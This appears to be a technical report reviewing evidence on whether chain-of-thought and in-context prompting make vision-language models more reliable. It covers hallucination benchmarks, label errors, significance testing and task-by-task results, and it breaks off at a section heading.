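# Chain-of-thought and in-context examples in vision-language models: the evidence on reliability

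## Reasoning prompts, example prompts and the meaning of reliability

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. The answers are often right, but a model may mention an object that is not in the picture, or give an answer that fits most similar pictures but not this one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement about an image that the image does not support.

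Chain-of-thought prompting and in-context learning change a model's answers without retraining it. In the first, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In the second, the user puts solved examples in the prompt and the model follows their pattern. Both methods came from text-only language models, where they raised scores on many tests. A higher score on image questions would not by itself show that a user can depend on the answers, so reliability needs to be measured separately.

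### From picture to tokens

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a network that aligns the encoder's output with text, and a language model (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical example. Its encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a vector. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network called the merger then compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single visual token. A token is the unit a language model processes, which in text is a word or part of one. The language model then handles visual and text tokens in the same way. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors also join the language model's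 context just as word vectors do.

The language model then writes its output one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token, selecting one and adding it to the sequence. At each step, a mechanism called attention draws information from earlier tokens, including the visual ones, so the order of the sequence matters. Google's Gemma 3 turns an image into 256 visual tokens, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that these cannot attend to a question placed after the image. The question therefore doesn't affect how Gemma 3 represents the image when it comes after the image. The model has to pick out the relevant detail later, while it processes the question and writes its answer.

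The model's answer also depends on what it learned in training, which can conflict with the picture. Qwen3-VL starts from a language model that Alibaba had already trained on text. The Qwen team first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more. A model trained this way learns many regularities that hold for most pictures, such as "birds have two legs". Papers call these learned expectations priors. They help when the picture is blurred, but they can override what the picture shows when it is unusual.

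### One question, three prompts

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with two blue cups and a white one, and a user wants to know how many cups there are.

| Method | What the model receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The photograph and "How many cups are on the table?" | 3 |
| Chain-of-thought | The same, with "Think step by step before you answer" | A blue cup stands beside the plate and another near the window. There is a white cup at the edge. That makes three. Answer: 3 |
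| In-context learning | A photograph of a shelf, "How many books are on the shelf?", "4"; a photograph of a yard, "How many bicycles are in the yard?", "2"; then the kitchen photograph and its question | 3 |

A shortened and extended form of the notation that Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, use for the first two cases gives:

- direct answering: a = M(I, q)
- chain-of-thought: (r, a) = M(I, p, q)
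- in-context learning: a = M(D, I, q)

M is the model, I the image or images, q the question and a the answer. The instruction to reason is p, and r is the rationale, the text the model writes before its answer. The set of demonstrations is D = {(I₁, q₁, a₁), …, (Iₖ, qₖ, aₖ)}, each with its own image, question and answer. A demonstration is also called a shot, so the kitchen prompt above is a 2-shot prompt, and a prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot. Users can combine the methods by adding a rationale to each demonstration.

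Because the rationale comes first, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

P(r, a | I, p, q) = P(r | I, p, q) × P(a | I, p, q, r)

As the second factor shows, chain-of-thought has the model answer from both the picture and its own description of it. Counting is easy if the description correctly lists the three cups, but if it adds a fourth that is not there, the invented cup becomes part of the input, in the same form as everything else the model has written. The wording of p can affect the outcome, and the early tests on school science questions used several forms.

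The formula does not establish that the answer depends on r. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination* that a model can go straight from its internal state to an answer, for example through a learned expectation, and produce a rationale that only looks like the basis for the answer.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The demonstrations only lengthen the sequence that attention can draw on. They may convey the format of an answer, the range of likely answers or something about the task itself, and telling which requires careful experiments on the choice of demonstrations. They also take up space in the prompt. Gemma 3 uses 256 tokens per image, so a 16-shot prompt contains 4,096 visual tokens before the image the model is asked about.

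### Reasoning that the user does not see

An ordinary model usually needs the instruction p to reason at length. Uppaal and colleagues note that reasoning models do so whatever the form of the prompt. Developers train these models to write long rationales by default, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a correct answer.

Papers sometimes report two kinds of experiment under the name "chain-of-thought". With an ordinary model, researchers can keep the weights fixed and change only the instruction. With a reasoning model, they usually compare it with the ordinary model it was built from, which has different weights. Jin and colleagues ran both kinds, on 14 ordinary and 8 reasoning models. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions that were trained differently in the final stage, so a gap between their scores reflects that training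 as well as the presence of a rationale.

It can be hard to get a direct answer from the newest commercial models. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that sets reasoning effort to "none". They produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before the visible response, depending on the problem. OpenAI bills for these tokens but does not show them. If a user asks for "one number and nothing else", the model still computes (r, a), in the notation above, and the user receives only a.

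Adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and the model determines when and how much to think. It might answer an easy picture question without reasoning, but researchers cannot guarantee a "direct" condition. Developers can turn thinking off in some other current models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at effort settings up to "high".

According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort and do not support "none", while GPT-5.1 defaults to "none". A published "direct" score for GPT-5 therefore probably includes some hidden reasoning, while a score for GPT-5.1 at its default setting does not. If a paper gives only the model's name and the prompt, readers cannot tell which condition it tested.

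### What accuracy leaves out

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. It is cheap to compute, but it gives the same credit to an answer that rests on the picture and to a lucky guess, and it treats a hesitant mistake like a confident one. Reliability, as later sections use the word, has four parts:

- The model invents few details.
- Its answers follow the image, so that they change when the relevant part of the picture changes. Researchers call this dependence grounding.
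- Its confidence matches how often it is right.
- It abstains, meaning that it declines to answer, when the picture lacks the needed information.

A model can do well on one aspect of reliability and badly on another, so comparing two methods requires a separate measure for each aspect. Even for invented details alone, no single measure has become standard, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models.

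### Counting invented objects

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, counts invented objects in image captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

- CHAIRi = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

In one of their examples, a captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. One of the three objects, the bench, was not in the image, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs for this single caption is 1.

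A program counts invented objects by matching words in the caption to 80 kinds of object that annotators had marked in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It groups synonyms ("player" counts as "person") and ignores everything else, so it doesn't penalise a wrong colour, a wrong number or an invented object outside the 80 kinds. Even for the 80 kinds, the annotators' labels don't always match the words people use in captions. The annotators had marked dining tables, for example, but people also write "table" for coffee tables. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they had to combine the object labels with human captions, because either source alone made the models appear to hallucinate more than they did.

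The greater difficulty for chain-of-thought is length, because a rationale is extra text. Li and colleagues asked early open models for "a short caption" and for "a brief description", which mean nearly the same thing. With the second wording, LLaVA's share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while its captions grew by about 40%. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a version of InstructBLIP wrote about 105 words for one wording and 10 for another, and its CHAIR score fell from 15.1% to 3.7% with the shorter output. If a method makes a model write ten times as much, the count of invented objects will probably rise even when the model is no worse at recognising objects, so a fair comparison has to account for length.

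### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid this problem. The model must answer yes or no to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version has six questions for each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three with the answer "yes" and three with "no". The absent objects for the "no" questions are chosen in one of three ways. The "random" setting uses any absent object, and the "popular" setting uses the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection. The "adversarial" setting uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as a keyboard where there is a mouse, so it directly tests whether a learned expectation produces a false "yes".

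POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes"): F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, and therefore an F1 of 67%. MultiModal-GPT showed this pattern in the first POPE tests, with an F1 of 66.7% and an accuracy of 50.0%, no better than random guessing. An F1 score on POPE is therefore hard to interpret without the share of "yes" answers.

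Yan and colleagues tested this weakness by negating the questions, which reversed every correct answer. Across 20 versions of open models from 2023, scores on the original and negated questions correlated at only 0.36. Qwen-VL-7B, whose original score partly reflected a habit of answering "no", dropped from 79% to 50%.

POPE's labels also contain errors, because they come from MSCOCO. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-examined all 500 photographs. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous; of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. MSCOCO's annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and missed people standing behind glass. The rates of wrong and ambiguous labels are large compared with the differences that POPE is supposed to detect. The 17 models tested had original F1 scores between 85.7% and 90.1%, averaged over the three procedures.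 With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

*DASH* (2025), a study of systematic hallucinations, found so much label noise among models' remaining false "yes" answers on POPE that it calls the benchmark saturated. Frontier models of late 2026 are stronger still, and a difference of one or two points between them on the original labels means very little.

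The audit by Yan and colleagues gives rougher figures for several tests. They judged 84% of a sample of POPE items valid. The figure was 74% for the captioning part of AMBER, a newer collection scored with CHAIR, where they looked for wrong captions and missing key objects.

A yes-or-no score also leaves out any explanation that comes with the answer. Yan and colleagues often saw a correct answer followed by an analysis that contradicted it. Uppaal and colleagues therefore score the rationale itself. A second model, the judge, splits the rationale into steps, separates those that describe the picture from those that only draw inferences, and marks whether each descriptive step is faithful to the picture. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of faithfulness on 300 questions, which is high enough to compare methods on average but too low to judge a single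 rationale reliably.

### Pairs of pictures

Researchers test whether an answer follows the image by changing the image and keeping the question. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with 1,129 yes-or-no questions, 165 original images and 181 images edited by hand, for example by flipping a picture or changing the figures in a chart. Some questions can't be answered without the image, such as whether two circles are the same size. Others have an answer that a model may know from training, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and an edited map can contradict that answer.

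Guan and colleagues report three scores. Overall accuracy is the share of individual answers that are correct. Figure accuracy counts an image only if the model gets every question about it right. Question-pair accuracy counts a question only if the model is right on every version of the image. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes" for the original image and "no" for the edited one. A model that ignores the image will give the same answer both times, which scores 50% on overall accuracy and zero on question-pair accuracy. Random guessing would average 25% on such pairs. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4V reached 31.4% on question-pair accuracy, and every other model stayed below 16%.

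A related measure, the image effect, is the change in the percentage of "yes" answers when researchers swap each image for one with the opposite correct answer. If a model answers "yes" for 70% of the originals and 55% of the altered versions, the image effect is 15 percentage points. A model whose answers always matched the images would score 100.

Yan and colleagues left HallusionBench out of their audit, and there seems to be no published error rate for its labels. HallusionBench uses handwritten questions instead of taking them from MSCOCO, which removes one known source of mistakes but not necessarily others. One wrong label is enough to invalidate a whole pair.

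### Confidence and abstention

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence in each, about 180 of them should be correct. Researchers either ask the model to state its confidence or compute it from the model's token probabilities, and the two results can differ.

Researchers test abstention by removing information that a question needs, either by covering part of the picture or leaving it out, and counting how often the model still answers. HallusionBench includes 178 questions for which the model gets no image and "uncertain" counts as correct. Jin and colleagues found that the models they studied did not abstain when critical visual information was missing. These included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both well behind the best models of late 2026.

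A system that abstains leaves some questions unanswered, so researchers report its accuracy together with its coverage, the share of questions it answers. A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 570 right has 95% accuracy at 60% coverage. Whether this is better than answering every question with 80% accuracy depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

### A gain of one point

Even where plain accuracy is the only available measure, comparing results question by question shows more than the total does. In an invented test of 1,000 questions, a model gets 800 right when it answers directly. With chain-of-thought, it gets 60 of those 800 wrong (losses) and 70 of the other 200 right (rescues).

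| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 740 | 60 (losses) |
| Wrong directly | 70 (rescues) | 130 |

Accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 80% to 81%, but 130 answers have changed, and 60 of the 190 errors are new. A hospital or company that had learned where the direct system fails would have to relearn some of this.

McNemar's test checks whether such a gain could be due to chance. It leaves out the 870 questions that both methods got right or both got wrong, and tests whether losses and rescues are equally likely among the rest. The statistic is (rescues − losses)² ÷ (rescues + losses), here 10² ÷ 130 = 0.77, which is below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 38% of tests, so the result is not good evidence that reasoning improved accuracy. With 130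 changed answers, a significant gain would have required at least 77 rescues against 53 losses.

Ten corrected answers and no new errors would also have raised accuracy by one point. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 tests. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a paper reports only two accuracy figures.

Some losses may be unrelated to reasoning. Models often select tokens partly at random, so two direct runs on the same questions will also disagree on some of them, and careful experimenters measure that disagreement first. If a test's labels are as faulty as POPE's, some of the 60 losses may also be correct answers to questions that the annotators labeled wrongly.

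## Early tests on school science questions

Researchers first tested written reasoning about pictures on school science questions. An early test in 2022 found a gain of about one point, and experiments over the next year found both large gains and large losses. Those models have long been superseded, and nobody can repeat the comparisons on GPT-6.2 Astra because it always reasons before answering. But researchers still use the prompts, and one of the experiments gave early evidence that a rationale can lead to a wrong answer when it includes a detail that isn't in the picture.

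### The ScienceQA questions

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school lessons. The questions cover natural science, social science and language, and 48.7% of them come with an image, usually a diagram. Most questions also come with a lecture on the general background and an explanation of the answer, so the set contains ready-made rationales. People with at least a high school degree got 88.4% of the test questions right, compared with about 40% for random guessing.

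GPT-3 could not take images, so Lu and colleagues gave it machine-written captions instead. It answered 73.97% of the questions correctly with two demonstrations that contained only answers, and 75.17% when the demonstrations also contained lectures and explanations. On the questions with an image, the gain was only 0.15 points. However, GPT-3 gave each answer before it wrote any reasoning.

When GPT-3 wrote the lecture and explanation before the answer, its accuracy on 1,000 test questions was 55.4%, compared with 73.6% when it wrote the answer first. Lu and colleagues think this is mainly because GPT-3 often stopped early or ran out of space before it reached an answer. If so, the drop is little evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy rose to 94.13% when they put the dataset's own lecture and explanation in the prompt, but these explanations often end by nearly stating the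 answer.

Models can also do well on ScienceQA without the images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 66.3% without images, against 24.2% for random choice in that paper's version of the test. Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *MMGist* (2026) found that models given only the text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of diagram questions, and 51.2% on the expert-level questions of MMMU. A higher score on ScienceQA may therefore reflect better knowledge of science rather than better use of the images.

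### A rationale about magnets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, investigated why reasoning before answering could lower accuracy. They fine-tuned a small language model on ScienceQA, training it further on the dataset's questions, explanations and answers. The model had about 200 million weights, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and at first received only text. The version trained to answer directly got 81.63% of questions right, while the version trained to write a rationale first got 69.32%. The second version's outputs were always well below the length limit, so the drop could not be explained by answers being cut off.

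They then divided the work between two models with the same design but separate weights:

- stage 1, writing the rationale: r = F₁(I, q)
- stage 2, answering from it: a = F₂(I, q, r)

The text-only version leaves out the image I, and q here includes the answer options and any accompanying text. The accuracies were:

| What the model writes | Text only | With image features |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 81.63% | 82.62% |
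| Rationale, then answer, in one output | 69.32% | – |
| Answer, then rationale, in one output | 69.68% | – |
| Rationale and answer in two stages | 78.57% | 85.31% |

Generating the rationale and the answer separately recovered nine of the twelve lost points, even without images. The model that wrote its answer before its rationale had also done badly, although the rationale could not have affected the answer. Much of the original drop therefore probably came from training one small model to produce both texts, rather than from misleading rationales.

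Some rationales were misleading, however. Zhang and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from the two-stage text-only version and found invented picture details in 56% of them. In one question, the model had to say whether two magnets, pictured with a north pole facing a south pole, would attract or repel. The text-only model could not see the picture and wrote that two south poles faced each other. It then correctly applied the rule that like poles repel, and so chose the wrong answer, "repel".

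To supply the missing information, Zhang and colleagues added a vision encoder. Attention let each text token draw on the encoder's patch vectors, and a gate then mixed the two sources:

H = (1 − λ) × H_text + λ × H_image

H_text represents the text, H_image is the information the text tokens take from the image patches, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network computes. With these features, the model corrected 17 of the 28 hallucination errors (60.7%), including the one about the magnets. Captions helped much less, raising overall accuracy only from 78.57% to 79.37%.

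The 56% comes from a sample of only wrong answers, so it is not a hallucination rate for all rationales. The sample was also small, so the share among all the errors could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 69%. The model still invented details when it had image features. In a new sample of 50 errors, Zhang and colleagues classed 80% as "commonsense mistakes", but this category includes misread maps and miscounted objects. In one case the model reported five particles on the left of a membrane where there were three, which is a hallucination in the sense used here.

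A word-overlap check would have missed most of this. Rationales generated without images still scored 90.73 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference. The wrong magnet rationale differs from the correct one by only a few words.

Written reasoning added 2.7 points when both versions received the image (right-hand column of the table), which is the fairest estimate of its effect. In a larger model, with 738 million weights, the gain was 5.9 points. These results are only indirect evidence about prompting, because Zhang and colleagues changed the models' weights, which prompting does not do. Stage 2 also learned from the dataset's own rationales, so it had little chance to learn when to disregard a bad one. A large model that gets only an instruction might rely on its rationale more or less than Stage 2 did.

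### "Let's think step by step"

The magnet picture can also illustrate the methods that need only a prompt. The simplest comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, who developed it for text-only models. It uses two prompts:

1. The first contains the question and "Let's think step by step". The model might write that opposite poles attract and that a north pole faces a south pole here.
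2. The second repeats the question and this text, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". The model completes it with "attract".

Kojima and colleagues added the phrase "Let's think step by step" to prompts for a version of GPT-3. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. They did not test images, and the phrase contains no instruction to look at one. A model asked about a picture of magnets could state the rule correctly and still guess where the poles are.

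### Describe first, then answer

In *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the question with this instruction: "First, describe the image information relevant to the question. Then, provide your answer." On the magnet question, the model would first write which pole of each magnet faces the other and then choose an option.

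They tested this on Winoground, a set of 400 items that each contain two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, so recognising the objects is not enough. The text score counts an item as correct if the model picks the right caption for both images, the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does all of this. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, improved on all three:

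| GPT-4V on Winoground | Direct | Description first |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | 69.25% | 75.25% |
| Image score | 46.25% | 68.75% |
| Group score | 39.25% | 58.75% |

The group score rose by a net 78 items, which is significant by McNemar's test however many items changed, but the text score rose by a net 24, which is significant only if no more than 150 changed. The text scores of two open models also rose, LLaVA's from 25.0% to 33.5% and InstructBLIP's from 17.5% to 31.5%, but neither started above the 25% expected from random guessing.

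Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and did not count invented details. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4V's descriptions to GPT-4, without the images, and asked it to analyse the two captions before choosing between them. GPT-4 reached a text score of 78.75%, compared with 80.00% for GPT-4V when it did the same with the image. The descriptions evidently contained most of what the task required, though they could also have contained errors that didn't affect the choice.

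### Split the question into sub-questions

DDCoT, short for Duty-Distinct Chain-of-Thought, assigns reasoning and looking to different models. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *DDCoT*, designed it for text-only language models. For the magnets it would work like this:

1. The language model splits the question into sub-questions, such as "Which poles attract each other?" and "Which poles are closest in the picture?"
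2. It tries to answer them under the instruction "Assume that you do not have any information about the picture". It answers the first from memory and writes "Uncertain" for the second.
3. BLIP-2, a separate vision-language model, looks at the picture and answers the uncertain sub-question.
4. The language model combines the answers into a rationale, after a warning that some of the information may be wrong.
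5. It receives the question again, together with the rationale, and chooses an option.

On the ScienceQA questions with images, DDCoT raised GPT-3's accuracy from 67.43% to 69.96% and ChatGPT's from 67.92% to 72.53%. The baseline was chain-of-thought with a few demonstrations, not direct answering. For GPT-3, it was Lu and colleagues' version, in which the model gives its answer before the explanation. DDCoT also uses BLIP-2 to extract relevant details from the image, while the GPT-3 baseline had only a general caption, so the gain may come partly from better information about the picture.

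Of the four prompting methods, this is the only one whose original paper measured hallucination. People rated the authenticity of the rationales:

| How the language model wrote the rationale | Authenticity |
|---|---|
| Step by step, no picture information | 0.883 |
| Step by step, with a caption | 0.602 |
| Sub-questions, without the "Uncertain" option | 0.783 |
| Sub-questions, with the "Uncertain" option | 0.855 |

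The first score is high at least partly because a rationale with no picture information tends to make few claims about the picture. A caption gave the model just enough information to invent details. In one example, the caption was only "a food web", and the model named animals the caption didn't mention. Allowing the model to write "Uncertain" in its reasoning, an early form of abstention, reduced such inventions.

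### List objects and relations first

Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, replaced the free description with a scene graph, a structured list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The procedure again takes two prompts:

1. The model receives the image and the question and writes the list in JSON, a standard data format. For the magnets it would contain two objects (left magnet, right magnet), their attributes (the position of each pole) and a relation (north pole of the left magnet faces south pole of the right).
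2. The model receives the image, the list and the question, with an instruction to use both the image and the list, and answers.

They compared this with direct answering and with the prompt "Let's think step by step" on several tests. SEED-Bench, in the upper half of the table, has general multiple-choice questions about images.

| Test and model | Direct | Step by step | Scene graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
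| SEED-Bench, InstructBLIP-13B | 48.2% | 37.6% | 56.9% |
| SEED-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.2% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| SEED-Bench, SPHINX | 71.6% | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| SEED-Bench, GPT-4V | 69.1% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Winoground group, InstructBLIP-13B | 4.5% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Winoground group, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.3% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| Winoground group, SPHINX | 16.3% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Winoground group, GPT-4V | 33.5% | 41.0% | 43.3% |

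The plain phrase lowered the scores of all three open models on SEED-Bench and raised the scores of all four models on Winoground. In later tests across many kinds of task, the effect also depended on the task. The scene graph scored higher than both alternatives in every comparison in the table, but with GPT-4V on Winoground its advantage over the plain phrase is only about nine items. GPT-4V's direct group score is also almost six points lower here than in Wu and colleagues' test, so differences in procedure can matter as much as the choice of prompt.

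Mitra and colleagues report only scores, with no count of invented objects or relations. To test whether the content of the scene graph matters, they gave LLaVA-1.5-13B a random one unrelated to the question. They report that average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 66.5%, compared with 69.9% for direct answering. That 3.4-point gap below direct answering is hard to reconcile with their results by question type, where no gap is larger than 1.7 points. Either one of the figures is wrong or the averages cover different questions.

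A retest suggests that the content of what a model writes before answering can matter very little. In *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025) tested two sizes of Gemma 3 on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Writing a scene graph first raised the smaller model's score from 40.00% to 44.54% and lowered the larger model's from 45.34% to 44.50%. With a scene graph from an unrelated image and question, the scores were almost the same, at 44.35% and 44.30%, so little of the smaller model's gain came from the scene graph's content.

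Researchers kept using these prompts after moving on from the early models. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) still used both "Let's think step by step" and the scene-graph procedure, and some later attempts to tie reasoning to the image also rely on structured output.

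## Twelve kinds of task with and without written reasoning

In the early tests, the same reasoning prompt could raise scores on one set of questions and lower them on another. Jin and colleagues looked for a pattern by comparing direct answering with chain-of-thought on twelve kinds of task. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and questions about several pictures, and hurt most with counting and locating objects. But most of the average changes are small, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

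### The twelve tasks

Jin and colleagues classed six tasks as perception, which mainly requires recognising what is in a picture, and six as reasoning, which requires several steps of inference. They used two prompts, one to "generate the answer directly" and one to think first, "as an internal monologue", and then answer. The table gives the average change in accuracy for the ordinary models when they reasoned first.

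| Task | Source and number of questions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *Perception* | | |
| General questions | MME, MMStar, MMT-Bench (600) | +0.5 |
| Reading text in images | TextVQA, OCRBench (400) | +0.8 |
| Locating a described object | RefCOCO, RefCOCOg (300) | −4.6 |
| Hallucination tests | HallusionBench, POPE (500) | +1.1 |
| Knowledge questions | A-OKVQA (200) | −3.3 |
| Counting objects | Super-CLEVR (200) | −4.8 |
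| *Reasoning* | | |
| Mathematics | MathVerse (200) | +6.1 |
| Science | MMMU (200) | +2.9 |
| Logic puzzles | PuzzleVQA (200) | +1.9 |
| Algorithm puzzles | AlgoPuzzleVQA (200) | +0.2 |
| Spatial questions | SpatialEval (200) | +0.6 |
| Several images | MUIRBench (200) | +4.9 |

With written reasoning, scores fell by an average of 1.7 points on the perception tasks and rose by an average of 2.8 on the reasoning tasks. In one mathematics question, four angles on a straight line measured x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 for x when it answered directly, but with reasoning it wrote out the equation and found the correct answer, 144. On questions about several images, models tended to describe each image in turn and then compare the descriptions.

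The same habit can cause errors in counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "9" when asked directly how many items a picture contained. When it wrote out its reasoning, it listed only seven of them and answered "7".

The figure for locating objects needs extra caution because part of the loss may come from the answer format. Papers call this task "visual grounding", a narrower use of "grounding" than the one in this report. The model is told to give an option's letter and then to give coordinates in the printed prompt. In the published example, InternVL3-38B gave two labelled corners with reasoning and four unlabelled numbers without it.

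The 1.1-point gain on hallucination tests measures only the final yes-or-no answers, not the rationales. In one question, GPT-4.1 had to say whether two tiles were the same colour. It identified the picture as the "Checker Shadow Illusion" and correctly answered yes, reasoning that the tiles in that illusion are known to match. The same argument would give the wrong answer for a picture edited to make the tiles differ.

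Jin and colleagues ran each question once per model and prompt, sampling tokens with some randomness. If reasoning changed whether a model was right on 40 of 200 questions, the net change would have to be at least 14 questions, or seven points, to be significant under McNemar's test. Averaging over many models reduces this noise, but the models all answered the same questions, and another dataset could give a different average. The five averages between +0.2 and +1.1 are weak evidence of any effect.

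### Puzzles and model size

On logic and algorithm puzzles, the averages combine gains for larger models with small gains or losses for smaller ones. Jin and colleagues did not test why, but the number of steps is a likely explanation. One algorithm puzzle shows fresh and rotten kiwis in a 3×3 grid, and the rot spreads to neighbouring cells every minute. A model has to read all nine cells and then update the grid until no fresh kiwi remains. A model that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time completes all ten 82% of the time, but at 90% per step it does so only 35% of the time. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a weak model has little to gain from written reasoning and can get questions wrong that it would have answered correctly without it.

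Large models also get some of these questions right without written reasoning but wrong with it. GPT-4o correctly answered 3 when asked directly for the missing number in a hexagon. When it reasoned first, it tried several patterns, arrived at 6, which was not among the options, and finally answered 8.

In *MME-CoT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar relation with model size. They compared a direct prompt with a step-by-step prompt on 293 perception questions and 837 reasoning questions. They call the change in accuracy "stability" for perception questions and "efficacy" for reasoning questions. The number in most model names is the size in billions of weights.

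| Model | Perception: direct → reasoning | Reasoning: direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.8% → 46.1% | 19.4% → 16.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 60.8% → 61.1% | 28.2% → 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.1% → 60.1% | 30.8% → 26.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 75.4% → 68.9% | 36.2% → 38.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 64.2% → 57.3% | 29.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% → 71.0% | 35.5% → 40.6% |

Written reasoning raised the larger Qwen2-VL's scores on reasoning questions and lowered the smaller one's. On perception questions it lowered both models' scores, the larger model's by about twice as much.

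Five of the 14 models in *MME-CoT*, including QVQ-72B and Kimi k1.5, kept writing rationales when the prompt asked for a direct answer, so their results are a poor test of the effect of written reasoning. Prompting the other nine to reason in writing changed their scores on reasoning questions by an average of only +0.1 points, but the changes for individual models ranged from −4.8 to +5.1.

### Where perception ends and reasoning begins

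To help label questions as reasoning or perception, Jiang and colleagues first tested GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B with both prompts on various types of question. A gain from step-by-step reasoning suggested a reasoning task, while no gain suggested perception or a model too weak to benefit. Human annotators then made the final decision for each question. The finding that reasoning harms perception therefore follows partly from how the questions were labelled, most directly for those two models.

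Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting the tasks by type, but they usually used one dataset to represent a whole type, which can matter a lot. In counting, for example, their models lost 4.8 points on computer-generated scenes of vehicles, whereas GPT-4o rose from 50% to 75% on the MUIRBench counting questions in the preliminary test for *MME-CoT*.

Thinking can help much more with one counting question than with another about the same object. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested twelve open models, from families including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, on objects built from coloured blocks. Thinking raised accuracy by 13.9 points when models counted the different colours. When they had to count the blocks of each colour, it raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.0%, compared with 93.3% for people.

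Average accuracy on the total number of blocks for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B fell from 37.4% without thinking to 19.8% with up to 4,096 thinking tokens. The thinking condition also included instructions for breaking down the task, so the differences do not isolate the effect of writing more. Still, finding the total requires working out a solid shape from two views, whereas colours are easy to list.

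A more useful division may be between tasks that need one visual judgment and tasks that combine several. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that models can make single judgments without explicit reasoning but have more trouble combining them. GPT-4o's results in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) fit this division. Chain-of-thought added only 1.1 points overall, mainly through gains on inductive and deductive questions. It helped little or hurt on finding differences between pictures, answering three-dimensional questions and counting patterns. Written steps seem to help when a model can already read the facts it needs from the image.

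### Models trained to reason

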